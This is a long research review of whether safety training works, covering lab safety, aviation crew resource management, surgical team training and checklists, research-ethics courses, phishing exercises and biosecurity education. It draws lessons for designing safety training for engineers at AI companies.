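When John Trant, a chemist at the University of Windsor in Canada, became co-lead of his department's safety committee, he wanted to know which kinds of training had been shown to reduce accidents. He found very little research, he told University Affairs in *Paper raises concerns about the lack of research on academic lab safety*. He and Dana Ménard, a clinical psychologist, then reviewed the existing research.

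Most laboratory researchers now get some safety training, but many get it late or get none for the hazards they face. In one survey that Ménard and Trant cite, 70 per cent of academic researchers had received training, but only 26 per cent had received it within 30 days of starting experiments. A quarter had no training in the specific hazard they worked with. In another study, only 10 per cent of students and staff felt their training had prepared them to help others and to step in when a colleague did something unsafe.

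Most evaluations of the courses were weak. They seldom had a control group, often tested several measures at once, and usually came from the people who had designed the programme. Only one study looked at specific teaching sessions with undergraduates, and the students reported improvements in their knowledge and attitudes but not in their behaviour.

Surveys of working researchers show a similar gap. In one study, over 90 per cent of researchers felt that their laboratory was safe, yet only 18 per cent of those at universities said they assessed the risks before an experiment. The figure was 36 per cent in government and 43 per cent in industry, which is still poor. Training alone can't explain industry's lead, since companies differ from universities in many other ways, including how much authority managers have over researchers.

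Ménard and Trant suspect that compulsory safety teaching can do harm. Undergraduate experiments are usually designed to carry little risk, so the safety rules can seem excessive or even silly. Students may learn to treat safety training as a nuisance, then take that attitude into a research laboratory where the chemicals are far more dangerous. An AI company might create the same problem by making experienced engineers click through slides about hazards they will never meet.

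Nobody can say whether training has reduced laboratory accidents, because there is no reliable count of them. The CSB recorded 120 accidents and three deaths in academic research laboratories between 2001 and Ménard and Trant's review, but this included only accidents serious enough that universities had to report them. In several studies, between 25 and 38 per cent of laboratory workers had had an accident or injury that their supervisor never heard about. If a course encouraged people to report more, the official number of accidents could rise even as laboratories became safer.

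The UCLA death led to some changes. Since 2017, the American Chemical Society has required authors in its journals to warn of hazards "as appropriate". In an earlier study, researchers searched chemistry journals for 11 dangerous compounds, including tert-butyllithium, and found 107 mentions but only one article that included a warning. The new requirement, however, still lets authors and reviewers decide when a warning is appropriate. Ménard and Trant concluded that, more than ten years after Sangji's death, there was no evidence that academic chemists had fundamentally changed how they approached safety.

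### What carries over to software work

The results on behaviour are the most useful part of this research for AI companies. The trials mostly tested specific actions that an observer could check, such as adjusting a workstation or taking precautions against infected blood. AI work involves similar actions, such as stopping a training run when a monitor raises an alarm, or sending an unexpected test result to the safety team. It seems reasonable to expect engineers who practise these actions to do them more often. The trials offer much less support for a course meant to make people generally more safety-minded, or to help them spot a danger nobody has described before.

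Slow, unclear feedback is a bigger problem. Someone who spills tert-butyllithium finds out at once because it ignites in air. An engineer who designs a poor test for dangerous capabilities may get a reassuring result, and any harm may occur months later in another company's product. Even then, people may disagree about whether the test, the product or the user was at fault. Trainers can partly make up for this with exercises based on past failures, because they already know what went wrong and can immediately tell trainees what they missed. It is unclear how well these exercises prepare people for ambiguous cases.

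Chemists learn little about rare accidents from their own experience. Suppose an industry has one death per 100 million hours of work, close to a figure that Ménard and Trant quote for large chemical plants. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of dying in an accident. In a workplace ten times as dangerous, they would still have about a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal accident before retirement, and could easily conclude that the precautions had been unnecessary. Institutions can make the same mistake. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers argues in *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* that some universities may never have a serious laboratory accident, and so have little incentive to improve. AI developers face the same difficulty with catastrophic risks, and have far fewer years of experience to draw on.

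Another difference is that almost all of the trials Robson's team reviewed taught trainees to protect themselves, whereas the people harmed by AI systems are mostly users or strangers. If hands-on training works best on dangerous jobs because trainees are afraid of being hurt, that advantage may shrink or disappear among engineers in a safe office. One of the farm safety courses arranged for trainees to meet injured farmers. An AI company could similarly invite people whom its products have harmed, though nobody has tested whether this would change what engineers do. Hospitals offer a closer comparison on this point, because a surgical team's mistakes usually hurt the patient.

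## Evidence from team training in aviation and hospitals

Surgeons took much of their team training from airline pilots. Both work in small crews with a clear leader, whose mistake can kill people while a junior colleague who noticed it keeps quiet. Airlines responded with training called crew resource management, now one of the most studied ways of teaching people to speak up. Evaluators have fairly good evidence that it changes how crews behave. They have never shown that it prevents air crashes, but there is some evidence from hospitals, where deaths are more common, that team training saves lives.

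### The accidents behind crew resource management

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of the KLM plane had started his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the Pan American plane was off the runway. The captain said emphatically that it was, and the engineer did not press the point.

The following year, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. His two colleagues mentioned the fuel several times, but neither told him plainly that they had to land at once. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people on board. American investigators blamed the captain for not watching the fuel and his colleagues for not making him understand the danger. They recommended training captains to involve their crews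 and other crew members to be assertive.

According to Flight Safety Australia's *Red Alert* (2006), researchers at a NASA conference in 1979 reported that more than 60 American jet accidents between 1968 and 1976 had involved failures in areas such as decision-making and leadership. Airlines introduced structured courses on these skills in the early 1980s.

Many pilots disliked the first crew resource management courses, which used games that had nothing to do with flying, and dismissed them as "charm school". Psych Safety's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* describes this reaction in summarizing a history by the psychologist Robert Helmreich and colleagues. Trainers then made the material more specific to aviation and extended it to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff. Helmreich's team suspected that this expansion, though necessary,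 had weakened the original focus on reducing error. When airlines later built the training into technical courses and checklists, some pilots could say only that it was meant to help them work together better, and had forgotten why that mattered.

### What a course contains

The US Navy's version covers seven skills: decision-making, assertiveness, mission analysis, communication, leadership, adaptability and situational awareness. Trainers break these down into specific habits. In closed-loop communication, for example, the person who receives an instruction repeats it back so the sender can catch any misunderstanding.

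*Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* describes the usual training sequence. Trainees learn about good teamwork in a lecture or small group, practise it in a realistic simulation, and then discuss their performance with a skilled facilitator, often using a video recording.

In the airline version, a full crew flies a complete trip in a simulator in real time. The instructor plays the air traffic controller and introduces a problem, such as a warning light that could mean several things, but does not stop the exercise to correct mistakes. The crew must divide the work and deal with the consequences of its decisions. At the debriefing, the facilitator might replay the moment the first officer noticed the problem and ask why he waited four minutes to mention it. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013), a meta-analysis of 46 samples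 from various kinds of work, found that debriefings improved performance, with an average effect size of 0.67.

Junior officers also learn a sequence for challenging a captain. One version, by the pilot and psychologist Robert Besco, has four steps. The wording for the Portland flight is invented.

| Step | What the junior officer does | What it could have sounded like near Portland |
|---|---|---|
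| Probe | Asks a question that draws attention to the problem | "How much fuel will we have when we land?" |
| Alert | States the danger | "If we keep circling, we'll run out of fuel." |
| Challenge | Says that the plan is unsafe and proposes another | "This isn't safe. We need to turn for the runway now." |
| Emergency | Announces that they will act, and takes over if necessary | "I'm taking control and flying us to the airport." |

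The sequence lets a junior officer begin politely but makes clear what to do if the captain does not respond. Captains learn it too, so they should recognise a mild question about fuel as a possible warning. The Portland crew raised concerns about the fuel but never insisted on landing.

### Effects on flight crews

Eduardo Salas, an American psychologist who studies teams, co-wrote three of the main reviews. *Team training in the skies* (2001), by Salas, Burke and colleagues, examined 58 published accounts of aviation courses. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), by Salas and other colleagues, added 28 accounts, including some from medicine and offshore oil. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (2008), by O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, pooled 16 studies.

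| Outcome | 2001 review | 2006 review | 2008 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Generally positive | Generally positive | Positive |
| Attitudes | Improved, counted as learning | Mixed, counted as learning | Large effect |
| Knowledge | Improved, counted as learning | Mixed, counted as learning | Medium effect |
| Behaviour | Generally improved | Mixed | Large effect |
| Safety of the organisation | Could not be determined | Could not be determined | Too little evidence |

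The behaviour results are the most useful, because people who have just taken a teamwork course know which answers are expected on a questionnaire about it. But crews may also behave better in a simulator, where they know an instructor is watching, than on an ordinary flight. The meta-analysis could use only a small part of the published research, so its large average effects are less certain than they seem. Attitudes also tend to slip back in the years after the first course, according to Helmreich's history.

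Salas and colleagues concluded in 2001 that the overall impact of the training "cannot be truly determined", and called for more and better evaluations. The effect on crashes is hard to measure because even a large airline may go many years without one. Regulators also made the training compulsory for airlines, which left few untrained crews for comparison. Aircraft and simulators improved over the same period, and airlines installed instruments that warn pilots they are about to fly into the ground. Flying became much safer, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the training. *Crew Resource Management and its Applications in Medicine*, a chapter in a review for the US government's health research agency, says only that the training may have contributed.

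Supporters of crew resource management training often cite a United Airlines flight that lost all its hydraulic controls in July 1989. The crew, helped by an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger, steered with the engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The plane broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived, and the captain credited the training. He may well have been right, though nobody knows what an untrained crew would have done.

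In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues describe crew resource management training as only one element of an organisation's strategy for managing error. They explain that the cultures of the pilots' profession, their airline and their country all influence what happens in the cockpit.

### Surgical deaths at Veterans Affairs hospitals

Deaths after surgery are common enough to be used to measure the effect of team training. The US Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the armed forces, ordered the training for its surgical hospitals but could not train them all at once. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) could therefore compare 74 hospitals that had started the programme with 34 that had not.

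Each hospital spent two months preparing with the trainers. It then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend the training together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to use a checklist to guide briefings before each operation and debriefings afterwards. Over the next year, the trainers interviewed and coached each hospital's team by telephone four times.

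The researchers used records of 182,409 operations between 2006 and 2008 to count deaths from any cause within 30 days of surgery. They adjusted the rates below for how ill the patients were and how complex their operations were.

| | 74 trained hospitals | 34 untrained hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations at the start | 17 | 15 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations at the end | 14 | 14 |
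| Fall in the observed death rate | 18% | 7% |
| 95% confidence interval for the fall | 9% to 24% | From a 20% fall to a 6% rise |

The trained hospitals therefore avoided about two more deaths per 1,000 operations than the others. The data covered about 850 operations a year at the average hospital, so the difference was fewer than two deaths per hospital per year, too few for any hospital to detect from its own records.

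The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate than the others and finished level with them, so part of their greater improvement could be recovery from a bad year. The trainers had not seen the death rates, so they did not pick hospitals for their bad records. But regional directors had ranked the available training dates partly by how ready their hospitals were, and a well-organised hospital might have improved without the course.

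Neily's team tried to correct for this by comparing hospitals with similar starting death rates, size, complexity and location. Before the correction, the death rate fell about two and a half times as much at trained hospitals as at the others. Afterwards, the ratio was about one and a half, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.1. Differences between the hospitals therefore seem to explain a good part of the original gap, and there may be others that the researchers did not measure.

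Another problem is that the researchers measured the change at untrained hospitals from 2006 to 2007, but the change at 32 of the trained hospitals from 2007 to 2008. If something else made surgery safer in 2008, such as a new drug or better intensive care, some of the apparent benefit of training in the main comparison might have come from that instead. However, the researchers also ran models that adjusted for trends over time.

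The death rate fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 for each additional quarter that a hospital spent in the programme. It also fell by 0.6 for each step up a four-point scale of how widely staff held briefings and debriefings. Both patterns make it more likely that the programme itself reduced deaths. However, staff reported their own use of briefings, nobody audited those reports, and hospitals that held more briefings may have been better run in other ways. The researchers also worked for the organisation that ran the programme.

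Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, found that complications also declined. The finding is useful but adds little independent support, because it comes from the same programme and has the same weaknesses. Even so, the Veterans Affairs research is some of the best evidence in any field that teaching people to speak up can save lives, though it studied training, checklists and coaching together and cannot separate their effects.

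### Pooled results from health care

*Saving Lives*, a meta-analysis by Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016), covered 129 studies of team training in health care, with 23,018 participants. It found improvements at each of Kirkpatrick's four levels, with average effect sizes between 0.37 and 0.89. *Team-Trained Healthcare Staff Can Reduce Patient Deaths by 15 Percent*, a report in the trade magazine Infection Control Today, also gives a 19 per cent reduction in errors.

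The figure for deaths deserves caution because most of the studies measured other things, such as patient satisfaction. Hughes's team also found that the data fitted the expected chain, in which learning changes behaviour and behaviour changes results. But a statistical model fitted to averages from many studies cannot show that one step caused the next. A well-run hospital, for example, might do better at every step for other reasons.

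In *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014) pooled 20 studies from acute care, such as emergency medicine and surgery. They found large effects on knowledge (1.05) and behaviour (1.25), but a small one on attitudes (0.22). They did not find enough evidence to say whether patients did better. The effect on attitudes was large in O'Connor's aviation studies, so a company can't assume that results will carry over from one profession to another.

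Much of the underlying research is weak. In the 2026 review *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments*, seven of the eight studies that measured knowledge had no control group. Some studies also measure outcomes that are only indirectly related to patient safety. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* describes a simulation course in a children's cardiac unit after which staff said they were more likely to raise concerns with the leader of a resuscitation team. The reviewers gave this evidence a C, the second-lowest of four grades. Finding out whether staff did speak up would require observing real emergencies. Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011) noted in *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training* that researchers in this field seldom observe behaviour directly.

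The effect also appears in better-designed studies. In *The effectiveness of teamwork training on teamwork behaviors and team performance*, McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues included only controlled experiments and found clear improvements in both teamwork and performance across 72 programmes. The programmes covered many kinds of teams, so the results support team training in general more than any particular hospital course.

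### The surgical checklist

A checklist is a much cheaper way to get a team to talk. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through some before the anaesthetic, some before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, and raise any concerns.

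Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Many health systems then adopted checklists, including Ontario's. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing results from the three months before each hospital introduced a checklist with those from the three months after. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but chance could explain both changes.

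One explanation for the difference is that Ontario's staff got too little training. Urbach's team acknowledged that more intensive team training might have produced a larger effect, and the Veterans Affairs hospitals had months of support along with their checklists. But the two results are closer than they look. Ontario's estimate was a 9 per cent reduction in the odds of death, with a confidence interval from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. At the Veterans Affairs hospitals, the death rate fell by roughly 12 per cent more with training than without it, well inside that range. Ontario's result is strong evidence that checklists didn't halve deaths there, but it doesn't rule out a benefit as large as the one Neily's team found.

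Staff may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but such reports can be badly wrong. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital that had recorded full compliance with the part of the checklist due before the first incision. Staff never completed all 13 items, and on average they completed 4. Poor take-up is therefore a plausible explanation for Ontario's result, but nobody can tell how much of the result it explains without similar observations there.

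Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because their death rate was already less than half the starting rate in the Haynes study. In the four richer hospitals in that study, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. But complications fell clearly in those hospitals and hardly at all in Ontario, so a low starting death rate can't fully explain Ontario's result.

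The first study may have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no control group and its hospitals had agreed to take part and knew that researchers were collecting data. A later Norwegian trial dealt with some of these problems by randomising the order in which surgical departments adopted the checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, but that there was no clear effect on deaths across the two hospitals. The checklist probably helps when staff actually use it, though by less than the 2009 figures for deaths suggested. The more worrying finding for anyone planning a safety programme is that a hospital can record full compliance while its staff skip most of the list.

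### What the better programmes have in common

Practice, feedback, repetition and training whole teams together are common in accounts of successful programmes, but the evidence that they caused the success is uneven.

Research on hands-on safety training supports practice, and it seems unlikely that anyone could learn to interrupt a superior from slides alone. Yet the Veterans Affairs learning day consisted of lectures, group interaction and videos. The programme added high-tech simulation only later, according to the patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. Staff did practise on the job, since they had to hold briefings and debriefings in their own operating rooms. A routine that makes people use the skill every day may matter more than an expensive simulator.

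The findings on feedback conflict. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefings help, but Hughes and colleagues found that health-care programmes with feedback were less effective than those without it. Perhaps some instructors gave feedback badly, or perhaps organisers added it where teams already had problems. The second finding is a good reason to train facilitators and check how they run debriefings, but it hardly justifies dropping feedback.

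Training whole teams makes sense because nurses who learn to challenge surgeons also need the surgeons to learn to listen. The hospitals in Neily's study closed their operating rooms so that whole teams could train together. But Hughes's team found that the mix of trainees made little difference to the results, and no study in this group randomly assigned hospitals to train their staff together or separately. An AI company that trains researchers and their managers together would therefore be relying more on common sense than on proof that joint training works better.

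The case for repetition is somewhat stronger. Deaths at the Veterans Affairs hospitals continued to fall with each quarter of the programme, and pilots' attitudes slipped over the years. *Team training can improve operating room performance* (Armour Forse, Bramble and McQuillan, 2011) reports that improvements following a hospital's team training disappeared within months. None of this shows how often people need a refresher, or whether coaching on the job works better than another day in a classroom.

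## Evidence from training in research conduct and computer security

Scientists and office workers resemble AI developers more closely than pilots or surgeons do, because they are mostly educated people who work at desks and whose mistakes often harm somebody else. Many have to take courses in research ethics or computer security, and evaluators have found mostly disappointing results for both. Biologists have also tried to teach one another how their research could be misused, but studies of that effort have mostly measured whether scientists have heard of the problem.

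### Courses in responsible conduct of research

American universities teach young scientists about topics such as fabricated data, plagiarism and authorship disputes in courses on the "responsible conduct of research". According to the National Academies' *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002), many institutions developed these courses because of a 1989 rule from the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. The rule covered graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on one of the agency's award schemes. The Online Ethics Center's *Introduction* to the subject explains that the National Science Foundation later introduced a broader requirement for the undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers it funds.

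Misconduct is rare and people hide it, so evaluators seldom try to count it and usually ask participants to respond to written cases instead. A case might describe a researcher who finds that two measurements spoil an otherwise clean result the day before her supervisor wants to submit the paper. The participant decides what the researcher should do, and the evaluators score how ethical the decision is.

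*A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 evaluations and found a modest overall benefit. Courses were more effective when participants discussed cases and practised making decisions. They were also more effective as separate seminars than as part of existing courses, which is a problem for universities that teach ethics to computing students through modules within other courses. But the separate seminars may have done better because the departments that set them up cared more about the subject and found better teachers for it.

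Discussion alone doesn't seem to be enough. In later pooled results, courses built on general discussion had an average effect size of 0.31, and courses that mainly taught people to follow rules averaged 0.37. Both did considerably worse than the best approaches.

*Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research has...* (Antes, Wang and colleagues, 2010) examined courses that universities were already running, whereas the evaluations in a meta-analysis often concern courses that someone designed carefully and wanted to test. The researchers contacted more than 200 instructors at 21 research universities and medical schools. Forty enrolled their courses, and 173 participants completed the test.

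These participants' decisions were no more ethical after the teaching, and their decisions on business matters such as bidding for contracts were worse. They paid more attention to the situation and to their own motives, but became less likely to seek help or consider other people's perspectives, and more likely to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding responsibility. The researchers suggested that the courses might have made people overconfident about handling ethical problems, though they had not tested this. If they are right, a safety course could make engineers better at recognising hazards but less likely to tell anyone about them.

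The study is too small to be conclusive, with only about four participants per course. The instructors had also volunteered for the evaluation, which would normally make the courses look better, because teachers who volunteer are probably more interested in the subject than those who refuse.

### Why written cases may not predict conduct

Someone who reads a case in an ethics test already knows that it contains an ethical problem, but a researcher in a laboratory must first notice the problem among the day's other tasks. Test takers also risk nothing by choosing the right answer, whereas a researcher who does the right thing might lose a publication or annoy the person who writes her references. Like flight crews filling in a questionnaire after teamwork training, test takers know which answers the teacher wants.

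Evaluators also use other measures. An appendix on evaluation from the National Academies gives knowledge and perceptions of the ethical climate as further examples of what a course might change. Both are useful, but neither measures what scientists do, and nobody has shown that the courses reduce misconduct.

Tests that use written cases also favour courses that teach with cases. In *A sensemaking approach to ethics training for scientists*, Mumford, Connelly and colleagues tested a course that teaches strategies for thinking through an ethical problem. According to a course description published by the National Academy of Engineering, it has ten blocks over two days, about 16 hours in all, with cases and group work. The researchers tested 59 doctoral students before and after the course and again later, and presented the results as preliminary evidence that it was effective. But by the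 end of the course, the students had spent two days practising something close to the test. The same is true of pilots who train and are tested in a simulator, but a simulator is much more like the job than a written case is.

*Effective strategies for research integrity training*, a meta-analysis of 75 effect sizes from 30 studies, analyses knowledge separately from other outcomes. Participants gained more knowledge when they discussed ethical standards and applied them. Courses that did well on the other outcomes tended not to cover standards at all. The most effective courses involved people emotionally in working out how to deal with a problem. They did better than courses based mainly on intellectual discussion, which many teachers consider the best method. A company may therefore need one kind of teaching to help staff learn its safety framework and another to help them use good judgement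 when the framework doesn't cover their problem.

Active teaching can also fail. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports on a short exercise meant to make scientists less accepting of such practices. The exercise did not work, and it seemed to encourage some participants to rationalise. The researchers concluded that reforming scientists' workplaces might work better than trying to reform individuals.

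There is a little evidence about behaviour. For *Research integrity in practice*, members of research teams wrote about discussing ethical dilemmas together. Many said they had become more aware of the issues, but only one described a concrete change to a project. Their team had cut the number of interviews, partly to avoid collecting data it did not need.

The best example of an ethics class changing what people do comes from outside research ethics. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* describes two randomised trials by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the second a direct replication of the first, in which classes on animal ethics led students to eat less meat at a local restaurant. But eating less meat is easier than telling a manager that his model is unsafe, and no one at the restaurant was likely to object.

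### A large test of phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Employers can test staff by sending harmless imitations and recording who clicks, so evaluators of anti-phishing training can measure real behaviour at work on a large scale. In "embedded training", anyone who clicks the link in a test email immediately sees a page of advice.

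Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month randomised experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Its staff include doctors and nurses as well as office workers in finance and IT. About once a month, each employee received one of ten fake emails. Chance had assigned everyone to one of five groups of roughly 3,950 people, and the group determined what appeared after a click:

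- an error message that did not mention phishing (the untrained group)
- a standard page of advice
- a standard question-and-answer exercise
- a page of advice about the email the person had just fallen for
- a question-and-answer exercise about that email

Averaged over the ten emails, about 14 per cent of the untrained group clicked, against about 12 per cent of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The kind of training made almost no difference, since the four trained groups all averaged between 11.9 and 12.2 per cent. The choice of email mattered far more, as these five examples show.

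| Subject of the fake email | Untrained group that clicked | Trained groups that clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

In an organisation with 1,000 employees, the training would prevent about 17 clicks per email, and about 120 people would still click. That is little protection if an attacker needs only one click. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once.

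Trained employees clicked on phishing links about an eighth less often than untrained ones. If training led to the same reduction in the hazards engineers overlook, a developer would have good reason to pay for it, because each additional hazard they caught could prevent some harm even if they missed others.

Ho's team found two main reasons for the small effect. Only people who clicked received any training, about a tenth of the staff in a typical month, and most of them ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff formally completed fewer than a quarter. The experiment is therefore a good test of what an employer gets for its money, but not of how much the material could help someone who studied it.

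Employees who completed interactive exercises were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email. Those who completed the static pages of advice tended to do worse later. The researchers could not rule out that people who finish an exercise they could have closed may be more careful to begin with, so the result does not establish that interactive teaching works.

The medical centre also required a yearly online course with videos and quizzes, much of it about this kind of deception. The software assigned the course to each employee a year after they last completed it, so at any time some had just taken it and others had taken it many months earlier. If the course helped and its effect faded, the odds of clicking should have risen with time since completion, but they fell by 0.2 per cent for every 30 days, a change too small to distinguish from chance. People who had finished the course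 within the past month did no better than those who were overdue.

This result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because nobody was randomly assigned to skip the course. If the course gave everyone a small, permanent benefit, the comparison would miss it. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, though, and would also be a reason not to repeat the course every year.

### Why other phishing studies found larger benefits

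Most earlier studies were more encouraging. In laboratory experiments, people who had received embedded training got better at spotting phishing and remembered what they had learned for at least several days. But participants in such experiments know they are supposed to be judging emails, while employees with a full inbox are trying to get through it. People also do best on tests given soon after training. In research that Ho and colleagues reviewed, scores on security quizzes had returned to their pre-training level after four or five months, and in one study the improvement disappeared after one month.

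Several field studies reported that staff clicked less as a programme went on, but had no untrained group for comparison. Without one, a change in the emails can be mistaken for an effect of training. In the California study, 31 per cent of untrained staff clicked on the vacation email and 3 per cent on the login email, so an employer who sent the first in January and the second in June would see clicks fall even if nobody had learned anything.

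Other studies compared people or organisations without assigning them at random. One covered eight months of embedded training for 19,000 employees and concluded that it helped people identify persuasive attacks. In another, which covered 7,089 organisations in Korea, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, but they may also have bought better email filters and hired more security staff. Existing differences between groups can also make training look less effective than it is. This may be why, among 2,000 employees at an American university, those who had completed awareness training were more likely to click than those who had not.

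Randomised studies of phishing training in real workplaces have mostly found little benefit. An early one, with three rounds of fake emails, found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff. A much larger one, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training may have made them more susceptible to phishing. In the trained group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained group. A specialist company had designed the training page according to accepted guidelines, but reading it was voluntary.

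Some of the same researchers later found a small benefit in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). Employees seldom read the material, so the researchers attributed the benefit to the periodic reminder that phishing exists. Ho and colleagues note that emails warning staff about the consequences of another failure worked just as well in that study. Its researchers concluded that people fall for phishing because they are not paying attention, even when they know what to look for, and that more mandatory training does not help.

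Another study suggests the same. One employer required staff who had failed at least five tests in two years to take an intensive course, a hospital-style remedy for repeat offenders. Afterward, they still failed more often than their colleagues. But they had been much worse to begin with, so the training could have helped somewhat without closing the gap.

The most promising result comes from an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026). They assigned 355 university students and staff to training in mindfulness, training in rules for spotting phishing, or no training. Ten days later, they sent a fake email asking for university passwords. People with mindfulness training were less likely to fall for it than those in either other group, and including pictures in the material made no difference. This fits the idea that attention is the problem. Unlike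 the California study, this one also gave training to everyone in the trained groups and tested them once, soon afterwards, so it can't show how long the benefit would last.

Staff often like phishing exercises, even if the benefit is small. In interviews, they have said the exercises keep them alert and let them test their knowledge.

Phishing is an imperfect model for AI hazards because most people decide whether to click in a few seconds. An engineer with a worrying test result may have hours to think about it and colleagues to ask, so knowledge could matter more. The comparison fits better when she is skimming a long log for something else and the warning sign is one line in it.

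### Teaching biologists about misuse

Research on how a virus spreads can help to stop an epidemic or to start one. Specialists call such research "dual use", and AI developers will recognise the problem. Governments and international bodies have called for scientists to learn about dual-use research, partly in the hope of creating a culture of responsibility.

The surveys behind these calls found widespread ignorance. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research showing that practising life scientists in countries as different as Britain, Kenya and Ukraine knew little about how others could misuse their work, or about the international treaty that bans biological weapons. *Microorganisms*, a later paper on biosecurity, describes a decade of studies with similar results and calls them unsurprising because life-science courses seldom cover the subject.

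Scientists' awareness that research can be misused depends heavily on their field. In a Swiss initiative described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, participants who worked with dangerous agents such as influenza virus said they considered security when designing experiments and often discussed it in the laboratory. Participants in other fields thought awareness was low among their colleagues, students, biosafety officers and institute managers. Graduate students said their university education had not covered misuse, even when it had covered scientific integrity and biosafety.

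*Unmet Expectations*, a more recent survey of life scientists, found a similar gap. Seventy per cent of participants had received training about laboratory accidents, but only 13 per cent about deliberate misuse and 7 per cent about the release of dangerous information. These figures are rough because the sample was small. For example, only 17 people answered a question about who or what their research might harm. They were more likely to have considered the public than crops, animals or the environment.

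Surveys like these make a reasonable case that biologists need teaching, but they can't show that teaching would change anything. A seminar on misuse will almost certainly make attendees more aware of it, at least for a while. None of these surveys tested whether teaching later led people to alter an experiment, ask for advice or hold back a detail from a paper, which would be more useful to know.

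One possible measure is how often anyone identifies research as worrying. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that American spending on biodefence rose by billions of dollars after 2001, much of it for work that could plausibly raise concerns. Yet people kept citing the same few experiments as examples of worrying research. The head of one of the main funding institutes reportedly said that, in recent decades, nobody had concluded in hindsight that a funded project should not have been funded or published. Dangerous projects may really be rare, or scientists and reviewers may fail to recognise them, and we cannot tell which from the numbers alone.

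Scientists also lacked a method for deciding whether to stop an experiment they had recognised as dangerous. The American proposals for overseeing such research set out a process for assessing it, but did not specify how to weigh its possible benefits against its possible harms. A developer that teaches engineers to spot worrying model behaviour without saying what counts as serious would leave them in the same position as those scientists.

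### Are cases and practice better than yearly modules?

These results suggest that yearly online modules change little, and that people develop better judgement when they discuss cases and practise making decisions. The claim about yearly modules is fairly well supported for phishing, mainly by one large study whose result agrees with how quickly people forget security lessons and how little attention they pay to them. The biology surveys did not test yearly modules, and the 2010 study by Antes and colleagues covered ordinary university courses, which may not have been online.

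The evidence for the second half is weaker. Two meta-analyses support the use of cases and active learning, but general discussion did poorly, and the exercise on questionable research practices failed. Embedded phishing training also gives people practice with immediate feedback, yet it reduced clicks by less than two percentage points. Practice seems to need enough time and attention to have much effect. The two-day ethics course had both, whereas most people who clicked on a fake email closed the training page within seconds.

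The larger difficulty is that evaluators judged the phishing courses by what employees did during an ordinary working day, but most of the ethics courses by what students wrote about hypothetical cases. The yearly security course might have looked like a success if evaluators had only given a quiz the same afternoon, and the case-based ethics courses might have looked less impressive if someone had followed the students into their laboratories. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would assign some people to a yearly module and others to practice with cases, then see how both groups behave at work.

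## Designing safety training inside an AI company

An AI company has to design its safety training from incomplete evidence. A sensible order is to find out what staff can't yet do, group them by role, choose content for each role, and then decide on a format and timetable.

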